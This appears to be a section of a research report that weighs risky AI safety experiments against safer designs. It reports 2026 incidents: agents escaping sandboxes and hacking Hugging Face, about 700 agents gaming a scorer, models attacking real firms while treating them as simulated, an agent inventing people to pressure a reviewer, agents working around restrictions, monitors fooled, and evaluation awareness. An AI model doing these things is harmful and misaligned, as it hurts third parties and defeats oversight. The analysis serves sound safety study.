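A proposal published in July 2026 would train models to recognise harmful reasoning rather than suppress it. Its writer argues that safety training leaves harmful patterns of reasoning in a model but separates them from anything that could correct them. Models would instead be trained on first-person accounts of harmful reasoning in which the narrator is tempted by it, recognises the danger and works out a better response. The model should then learn to associate the harmful pattern with its correction.

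The writer compares this to the immune system, which learns to recognise and respond to threats, and to companies that send staff fake phishing emails and explain the warning signs to anyone who clicks. The writer also draws a comparison with US forest management, where decades of putting out every fire let fuel build up for larger ones.

The proposal makes predictions that researchers could test:

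- When someone tries to trick a conventionally trained model into harmful behaviour, internal activity linked to the harmful pattern should rise without any matching rise in corrective activity. In a recognition-trained model, both should rise together.
- Tricks of this kind should succeed less often against recognition-trained models.
- A planted trigger like those in *Sleeper Agents* should activate the correction along with the fault, which would make the fault less dangerous.

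If both kinds of training produced the same internal activity, the writer says, the hypothesis would be wrong.

The proposal includes no experimental results, and its starting point is doubtful. A model may retain the idea of poisoning someone without tending to recommend it, and it needs the idea to recognise a poisonous recipe. The multiple-choice experiments also suggest that conventional training sometimes removes a simple fault altogether.

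In practice, thousands of vivid accounts of harmful reasoning could also teach a model the reasoning more effectively than the correction, since ninety harmless biographical facts were enough to make GPT-4.1 adopt the persona of Hitler. The writer acknowledges a similar danger in biology, where a faulty immune response can cause autoimmune disease or make a later infection worse.

The closest experimental support is that DeepSeek-V3.1 showed less hidden misalignment when its training data included the reasoning behind the wrong answers. But that reasoning gave the model an innocent explanation for a bad answer, whereas the proposal would teach it to recognise bad reasoning as bad. A direct test would need few resources. Researchers could train two copies of a small model organism, one by each method, and compare them in a sealed laboratory.

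### How open the question is

There is strong evidence that safety training can hide a fault, and fairly good evidence that it can remove a simple fault that researchers already know about. Nobody knows how often each happens in the largest commercial models. Developers can't count the hidden faults in their own models, and most of the experiments planted a known fault, often in a small model, so their results may not carry over to real use.

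The multiple-choice and Gemma repairs are evidence against the view that safety training normally hides harmful behaviour rather than removing it, so supporters of a duty to test can't assume that it does. But hiding has appeared in several models and under several kinds of training, so opponents can't treat it as a remote possibility. In the formula for the value of a test, the probability that a safety method will later fail is well above zero, but nobody has good grounds for a precise figure.

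None of these experiments put a deliberately altered model into a public product. The *Sleeper Agents* models stayed in the laboratory, and Google's run was separate from its products. Anthropic tested an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for blackmail in a scenario set at a fictional company. MacDiarmid's team used a misaligned model on a real codebase, but only internally. Dubiński and colleagues published their code, which could help others build similar faulty models, though the faults are mostly crude and of little use to a criminal.

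The public's exposure came from ordinary products instead. Google released Gemma with a tendency to produce distressed text, and *Gemma Needs Help* mentions widely shared reports of Gemini deleting a whole project after what looked like a crisis of confidence. People also use Claude models that Anthropic trained with inoculation prompting, although researchers have since found that the technique can leave hidden triggers in other models.

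## Harm that has occurred when safeguards were lowered or people were not told

The laboratory studies of suppression give little evidence of how much harm a less contained experiment would do. Two other kinds of work give better evidence. In 2026, several organisations tested AI agents' hacking ability with safeguards off, and some of the agents broke into real companies' systems. Researchers have also experimented on people online without telling them.

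Nobody running the hacking tests meant to cause harm. Most of the tests measured what a model can do, not whether training had hidden or removed a tendency. They still matter here because a suppression experiment outside a sealed laboratory would also use a model with fewer safeguards and rely on barriers to contain it and staff to watch for trouble. The danger is probably lower with a chatbot that only writes text, since a hacking test instructs the model to attack something.

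### OpenAI's hacking test and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and use a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left out its classifiers so it could measure the most the models could do and decide which safeguards a public release would need.

The isolation meant to protect outsiders failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents passed messages to each other through a shared internal service and used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

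Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the models it offers the public. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had to rebuild systems, replace credentials, bring in outside specialists and report the attack to the police. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to a model with downloadable weights, which they could run themselves.

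Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the test. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test itself, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on this test. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

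The investigation did produce useful knowledge. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that impossible tasks and very long working times had pushed the agents towards riskier methods. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a separate review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The review found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check that the agents were trying to beat.

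Outsiders still could not examine everything, because OpenAI asked the two groups to cover only 7 to 13 July and did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

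### The same test with production settings

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. The test compared the light instructions OpenAI uses in research with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. With the commercial setup, the propensity to attack could fall more than 100-fold. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary, and OpenAI reports only the ratio, not the underlying rates. A 100-fold drop from 20% would leave one attack in 500 runs, while the same drop from 1% would leave one in 10,000.

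The finding suggests that ordinary customers face far less danger than the incident alone implies. It is also evidence about suppression, although OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure capability. Instructions and software around a model do not change its weights, so if they account for the drop, the model still has the tendency to attack and the production settings only suppress it.

Supporters of safeguard-lowering experiments can point out that with the production settings on, researchers would have needed about 100 times as many runs to see the same number of attacks. Opponents can reply that removing those settings also made the model about 100 times more likely to attack someone. However, the agents would have shown the same tendency to attack if the barriers had kept them from reaching a real company.

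### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents in July and a fourth in August. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside testing company, Irregular. The models' safety training was the only usual safeguard still in place. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error that neither company had noticed gave the models access.

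| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorised access |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | Access to credentials and several hundred database rows; deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | 15 systems ran it; the model entered a security company's database |
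| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Unauthorised access, until the model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the first three incidents the next day and started notifying the victims on 27 July. The earliest incident happened in April, so at least one organisation had gone about three months without a warning. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and came to light only in August.

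Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning treated the targets as simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and pursued their task recklessly. In one check, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

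Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models always correctly stated that the setting was simulated before doing harm.

These results bear on suppression because the attacks happened despite safety training. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. The laboratory studies of suppression found similar gaps in coverage.

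In a later Anthropic experiment, by contrast, the model being tested could not reach any real company, because another AI model imitated every tool and outside system. The tested model was a true model organism, which Anthropic had deliberately trained in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. It attacked imaginary companies and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and it behaved worse than Anthropic's commercial models did in the same simulations.

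### Open internet access in a British government test

The models in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests were supposed to be offline, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its agents to the internet. It also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers, to see what the models could do with the resources of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which AISI compared two simulated networks that the agents had to break into.

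In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes. The reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting damage, but the agent had tried to deceive real people who had not agreed to take part in a test.

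AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. They briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI told the software platform GitHub, which helped it notify the users involved. This was the quickest known response to any of the hacking tests that went wrong in 2026.

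Some of the instructions contained mistakes that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, and AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The argument for testing while models are weak depends on testers noticing when the models become more capable.

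AISI says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, and it did learn that an agent may try to deceive people without being told to. However, it concedes that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One of the people it depended on was an unpaid volunteer who did not know they were acting as a safeguard.

### Google, Meta and the Philadelphia police

Google's case happened before most of the others but became public later. In May 2026, Gemini models broke into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular, the company that built Anthropic's exercises. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes the incident to an apparent configuration error and reports that Gemini took no information. Google says it informed the companies and changed its procedures (Free Press Journal, *Gemini Autonomously Hacked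 Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

The public did not find out until *The Wall Street Journal* reported it in September. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticises Google for keeping quiet for months. A company can reasonably warn the victims privately first, but an early public account might have led other developers, especially those that used the same testing company, to check their own tests before July.

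Meta announced on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), said that an error by Irregular had given the model internet access during a test. Meta has disclosed little about the harm but has promised a full retrospective. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the OpenAI case, in which the agents forced their way out, though the difference hardly matters to a company whose systems are broken into. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

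In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, without any hacking. This was one of several unintended actions on real websites, from evaluations and internal work, that Anthropic reported in October. The missing safeguard was a barrier between the agent and the live internet. Anthropic found that in most of these cases the agent had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and it called the overall impact minimal.

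The website marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted very little police time. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable.

None of these organisations has reported a physical injury. That is reassuring, but nine incidents without an injury are still compatible with an injury rate as high as one in three, by the 3/n rule used earlier for laboratory infections.

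### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what its models wrote and did) and found no other case as serious as those four. Dividing the number of transcripts by the four incidents gives about one incident per 120 million transcripts, which makes the danger seem negligible.

The four incidents involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. The table divides the number of harmful runs by several possible denominators and shows how many harmful runs to expect at each rate if a laboratory ran 1,000 more tests.

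| What the denominator counts | Total | Harmful runs | Rate | Expected in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wide search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million | 0.000015 |
| Transcripts flagged for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.0008 |
| Hacking tests in Anthropic's first search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 0.04 |
| AISI's runs, with internet access and classifiers off | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 | 82 |
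| AISI's runs with Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 | 209 |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 14 million. The wide search deliberately included everything from training tasks to the logs of minor helper agents, and most of those models had no way to reach an outsider. Counting them understates the risk from the models that could. If Anthropic added another 500 million transcripts of sealed training tasks, the rate would halve without any test becoming safer.

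Even the second row is too broad, because the search flagged transcripts for signs as weak as a web address. The best denominator for a hacking test would be the number of runs in which a capable model had its safeguards off and a working internet connection, but Anthropic has not published that figure. AISI's runs meet those conditions, but they may overstate the risk because AISI counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Some of AISI's agents also reused accounts and material left by an earlier agent, so the ten runs were not independent.

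The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed the January case because it overlooked a set of transcripts. The wide search used Claude to review the flagged records, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning could cause one of its automated monitors to mistake a real attack for a simulation. Anthropic reported only cases at least as severe as the four, so the total would exclude milder actions such as the false police tip.

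A rate per transcript also hides the fact that a single mistake can affect many runs. One testing company's configuration errors contributed to incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta. Counting incidents per year is another way to estimate the risk. Anthropic began running hacking evaluations in February 2025 and had four serious incidents in the following 18 months, or nearly three a year. The equivalent figure for infections in high-security biology laboratories was about 0.002 a year. A stolen password is far less serious than an escaped virus, but AI laboratories clearly cannot cite the biologists' safety record as evidence that their own experiments are safe.

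The large denominator makes it less likely that Anthropic has overlooked hundreds of similar break-ins, but it does not help anyone decide whether the next test with safeguards off is safe enough.

### Facebook's study of emotional contagion

In the studies of people online, researchers intended to affect the public, and the missing safeguard was consent. In the best-known study, Facebook's experiment, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock tested whether emotions spread through written posts alone (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014). For a week in January 2012, they changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds. Some people saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, others saw fewer negative ones, and control groups had posts removed at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

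People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words and fewer negative ones. The researchers concluded that emotions can spread online without face-to-face contact. Critics noted that counting words is a crude measure of mood, since the software could treat "not happy" as positive.

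Facebook did not tell users about the experiment at the time, and the public learned of it from the journal article nearly two and a half years later. The article stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy, but *Forbes* reported that the policy had not mentioned research until four months after the experiment. Critics also worried that the sample might include teenagers and people with depression. The journal published an expression of concern about consent, and Kramer wrote that the benefits of the research might not have justified the anxiety it caused.

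Defenders argued that Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, so the study added very little risk. Meyer and several other bioethicists warned in *Nature* that the outcry could lead companies to run such experiments without publishing them.

Both sides relied on the small size of the effect. If a change of one word in 1,000 is too small to hurt anyone, the finding also seems too small to matter. The researchers replied that even a tiny effect would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on a network as large as Facebook. But the same reasoning applies to harm, because a small average change could include a few people who felt much worse. The study could not have detected them because it measured words, not well-being.

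### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some were tailored to the person's age, gender and politics, which another AI model had guessed from their earlier posts. To measure how persuasive language models are in real debates, the researchers counted how often people awarded a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed mind.

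According to the team's draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The AI accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers also used a model to guess users' personal details. Their prompt falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. This was a way of lowering the model's safeguards.

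The researchers told the forum's moderators only after collecting their data, and the moderators told members on 26 April 2025. Members had described painful experiences to what they thought were people. The moderators complained that the study broke the forum's rule on undisclosed AI, and that the team had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the university's ethics committee. They also said that OpenAI had used posts from the same forum to study persuasion without experimenting on the forum's members. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

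The team replied that the question was important, that a person had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that telling people would have spoiled the result. The last defence is plausible, because people may respond differently if they know they are debating a machine, but it does not explain why the accounts had to pose as abuse survivors. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as fully as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding.

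The university first argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because they were important and the risk was low. The moderators wanted the study to stay unpublished so that others would have no incentive to copy it. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish it formally. That decision may deter others, but it also meant that the members had been harmed for a result that few scientists would now use.

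### Unsolicited emails from the AI Village

The AI Village is a public project in which AI agents from several developers pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer and email account. Sage, the non-profit that runs it, wants people to see how agents behave when they work for long periods with little supervision. The project used ordinary commercial models and was not testing a safety method.

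In December 2025, Sage gave the agents the goal of performing random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. Other well-known programmers received similar messages. Pike reacted furiously in public. In an earlier project, the agents had written about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained errors or made-up information. Many never arrived because the agents had made up the addresses too.

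The messages were signed, so the recipients knew at once that an AI agent had written to them, but nobody had asked their permission beforehand. The harm to each was a few minutes of annoyance. Willison, who investigated the emails, objected that a person should decide whether to contact a stranger. Sage told its agents to stop sending unsolicited email. A defender can say that the public learned something real about agents with very little harm, although Sage could have learned much the same by having the agents write drafts for a person to approve.

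The models' safety training was fully in place but made no difference, because it teaches them to refuse harmful requests, and writing a thank-you letter does not look harmful.

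## Whether safer designs can answer the same question

The AI Village could have learned much about its agents from unsent emails, and OpenAI studied persuasion with posts from r/changemyview without experimenting on the forum's members. If researchers can learn as much from a safer design as from a riskier one, none of the three positions supports the riskier one. Even for supporters of a duty to test, exposure is valuable only for what it reveals, and the research codes already forbid avoidable risk. The case for a riskier design therefore depends on how much more researchers would learn from each increase in exposure.

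### The gain over the next-safest design

Marginal information is what a riskier design adds to what the next-safest design would show. In the earlier example, where a sealed test had a 0.4 chance of detecting a failure and a riskier one 0.5, the riskier test added only 0.0006 L, a fifth of its value alone. If L, the possible loss, is serious harm to 100,000 people, the riskier test spares 60 more people than the sealed test would, compared with 300 if no sealed test were possible. Ignoring false alarms, the extra harm it can justify also falls to a fifth.

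This calculation assumes that the riskier test would catch every fault the sealed test catches, plus a few more. If the two tests instead caught faults independently, running both would detect 70% of them (1 − 0.6 × 0.5). That is 30 percentage points more than the sealed test alone, which is worth 180 people. A riskier design is therefore most valuable when it finds different faults, and its supporters should name the faults they expect a sealed test to miss.

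The safer design also has risks, which researchers should subtract in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four of the company's break-ins happened in tests that were supposed to be offline.

The table lists five designs, from least to most exposure.

| Design | People exposed | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
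| Small model in a sealed laboratory | Staff | Whether a training method can hide a fault, and sometimes how | Faults that appear only in larger models |
| Sealed copy of the full model with simulated users | Staff; outsiders if containment fails | Behaviour in long conversations and rare situations | Human reactions; behaviour that changes when the model suspects a test |
| Second model that answers real conversations, with its answers withheld | Staff; users' privacy is also at stake | How often ordinary users would get harmful answers | Human reactions; very rare faults |
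| Informed adult volunteers | Volunteers and people close to them | Whether people notice, believe and follow bad answers | Effects on people too vulnerable to take part |
| Small staged release with a stopping rule | Users and third parties | What happens in real use | Rare harms, and harms that take a long time to appear |

### Small models and planted faults

Many of the experiments on suppression used small models, which take little compute to retrain and can do little damage if their files leak. However, a larger model may react differently to the same test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Some runs began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, the cheating rate fell from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1 and from 34%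 to 7% for Fable 5.2. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one task, so the result is tentative. But if two versions of one product can react so differently, researchers who test only a much smaller model could easily miss such a reaction.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism that also applies to planted faults and staged misbehaviour. It compares research on AI scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously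 prompting the right signs.

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI think that scheming research often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also object that it describes models as if they had beliefs and intentions. In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and it did, which could simply mean that it was following instructions. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the researchers had ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The scenario showed that the model could produce blackmail, but gave little indication of how often it would do so in real use.

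Summerfield's team suggests testing the same conflict with a harmless story. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers as much over desserts as over an order to shut down, conflicting instructions are enough to explain both results.

Researchers who build model organisms agree that controls are essential when a study estimates how likely a model is to misbehave, because anyone can get a high rate by asking the model to misbehave. But they think controls matter less in a stress test. If a developer claims that its model always follows its rules, one clear violation refutes the claim, however contrived the situation. They also point out that the blackmail study presented its scenario as artificial from the start.

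Both sides' arguments apply to the three-arm experiment. Arm C is a stress test, so it can expose weak checks even if its planted fault would never arise naturally. Arms A and B estimate how often harmful answers occur, so each needs a fair comparison, and the other arm provides it. They also need realistic questions, but researchers can get those without showing anyone the answers.

### Simulated users

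Researchers can have another language model play the user, which lets them run thousands of long conversations in an isolated test environment. But models are poor substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 31 models and 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The best model scored 76.0 on a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

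The simulated customers gave too much information at once, showed little real uncertainty and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. Using a more capable model did not reliably improve the imitation.

The errors also affect some groups more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested simulated shoppers against people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

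Simulated patients can also be a poor substitute for people in tests of medical chatbots. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, people and simulated patients consulted the same chatbots about the same medical scenarios. The simulated patients chose the right kind of care 57.3% of the time, which was better than the people did on average, but their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. If the simulated patients scored ten percentage points higher on one scenario than on another, the study's estimates imply that people would score only two or three points higher, with wide margins of error.

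Simulated users are still useful for comparing arms A and B, since the same unrealistic users talk to both. But they are a poor way to find out whether an ill, frightened person would follow bad advice.

### When a model suspects a test

Another weakness of sealed tests is that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

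The model was right to suspect a test, and suspecting one doesn't mean it changed its behavior. But suppose it behaved well whenever it suspected a test. A fault that would appear in 10% of unsuspecting runs would then appear in only 0.4% of test runs, and researchers would need 25 times as many runs to see it equally often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

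It is less clear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an internal audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, an AI judge found signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

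*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and naming the wrong purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one. A sealed test may therefore overstate the danger if the model misunderstands the test's purpose.

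Test awareness could also bias the comparison between arms A and B. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but made the models more aware of their situation. If ordinary safety training has a similar effect, arm A might do better than arm B partly because it is better at recognising tests.

Researchers have some ways to check whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The developers of a model called Beam compared how often it mentioned being tested during safety tests with how often it did so in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also alter the internal activity linked to test awareness and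 see whether the model's behaviour changes. *The Evaluation Differential* recommends narrowing the safety claim when a model behaves differently in tests and in real use.

When a model thinks it is being tested, its good behaviour loses more value as evidence than its bad behaviour does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July hacking incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the setting is simulated, because the same reasoning had accompanied attacks on real people.

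If suspicion cut the sealed test's chance of detecting a failure from 0.4 to 0.2, the riskier test's advantage would grow from 0.1 to 0.3 and its extra benefit would triple to 0.0018 L. That would strengthen the case for exposure, unless another safe design avoided the problem.

### Real conversations with the answers withheld

Researchers can take past conversations with a released model, ask a second model to write the next answer, and record that answer without showing it to anyone. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details first.

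The method largely solved the problem of test awareness in ordinary chat. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and about 99% or more of those from traditional tests.

The method also predicted behaviour after release fairly well. The team forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways and compared the forecasts with real use. Across several releases, when the frequency of a type of harmful content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for tests built from difficult prompts. But many rates barely changed between models, and overall the method did no better than assuming that nothing would change.

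Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software, which better engineering could reduce. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

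OpenAI tested models that it planned to release, but the method would work just as well on a deliberately weakened model. Researchers could count the extra harmful answers from arm B without sending any of them to users.

The method cannot show what a user would have done next, because the real user was replying to a different model. It can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic answer occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of including one. Graders also often depend on a model's written reasoning to recognise deception. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

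### Realism and containment for agents

Recorded answers are harder to use with agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its last one did. If the agent deletes a file, the file should be gone when it looks again. Williams and colleagues explain that researchers can rarely recreate every outside system, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they want to predict.

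In one experiment, a second model imitated the agent's tools. It had the original record of the work, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a third model was shown a real and a simulated record and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model lacked the extra material, the third model chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. The experiment used coding work by OpenAI's own staff, so it is weaker evidence about agents that deal with strangers online.

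A convincing copy of a real environment may not be enough if the task itself looks suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the environment, such as an oddly empty folder, from clues in the task. Researchers can fix the folder, but many of the dangers they want to test arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to AI models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however good the copy was.

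Realism and safety also conflict at a deeper level, because a safe test has to limit the damage an agent can do, while an agent doing useful work needs enough power to do some. A capable model could detect a test by looking for those limits. Researchers can hide the limits for a while with better copies of real systems, but only giving the agent real power would remove them completely, and the test would then be unsafe. AISI's July exercise was realistic partly because its agents could reach real people, and that access also put those people in danger.

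Live testing is not the obvious next step. A sealed test can still find faults in models that do not recognise it as a test, and a bad result is still useful. Researchers can also add one real element at a time, such as a website whose owner has agreed to the test, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it does not, a fully live test would add less.

### Volunteers and small releases

Studying how people react to bad advice requires human participants, but they need not risk their own health. Participants in the medical study used chatbots to answer questions about patients in invented scenarios. Informed volunteers could use arm B in the same way, and researchers could see whether they noticed its mistakes or accepted them. Afterwards, staff would correct any bad advice in case a volunteer remembered it. People may think less carefully about an invented illness than about their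 own, so the results would be an imperfect guide to real use, but they would be better evidence than the reactions of a simulated patient.

A small staged release comes closer to real use. The developer gives the altered model to a few users, checks for harm, and adds more people only if the results are good. The developer also sets a stopping rule in advance, which states what would end the trial, such as one serious injury or a certain number of dangerous answers.

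A small release is bad at finding rare harms. If none of 1,000 users is seriously injured, the true injury rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, by the 3/n rule. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million users. A few hundred users would reveal mostly common harms, which recorded answers or volunteers would probably reveal first.

A stopping rule also depends on the developer learning of the harm. The developer can count dangerous answers within hours, but may never learn that someone stopped taking medicine. If reports take four weeks to arrive and all users join on the first day, every user is exposed for four weeks before the rule can take effect. Adding users in stages reduces that exposure.

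### Effects over months of use

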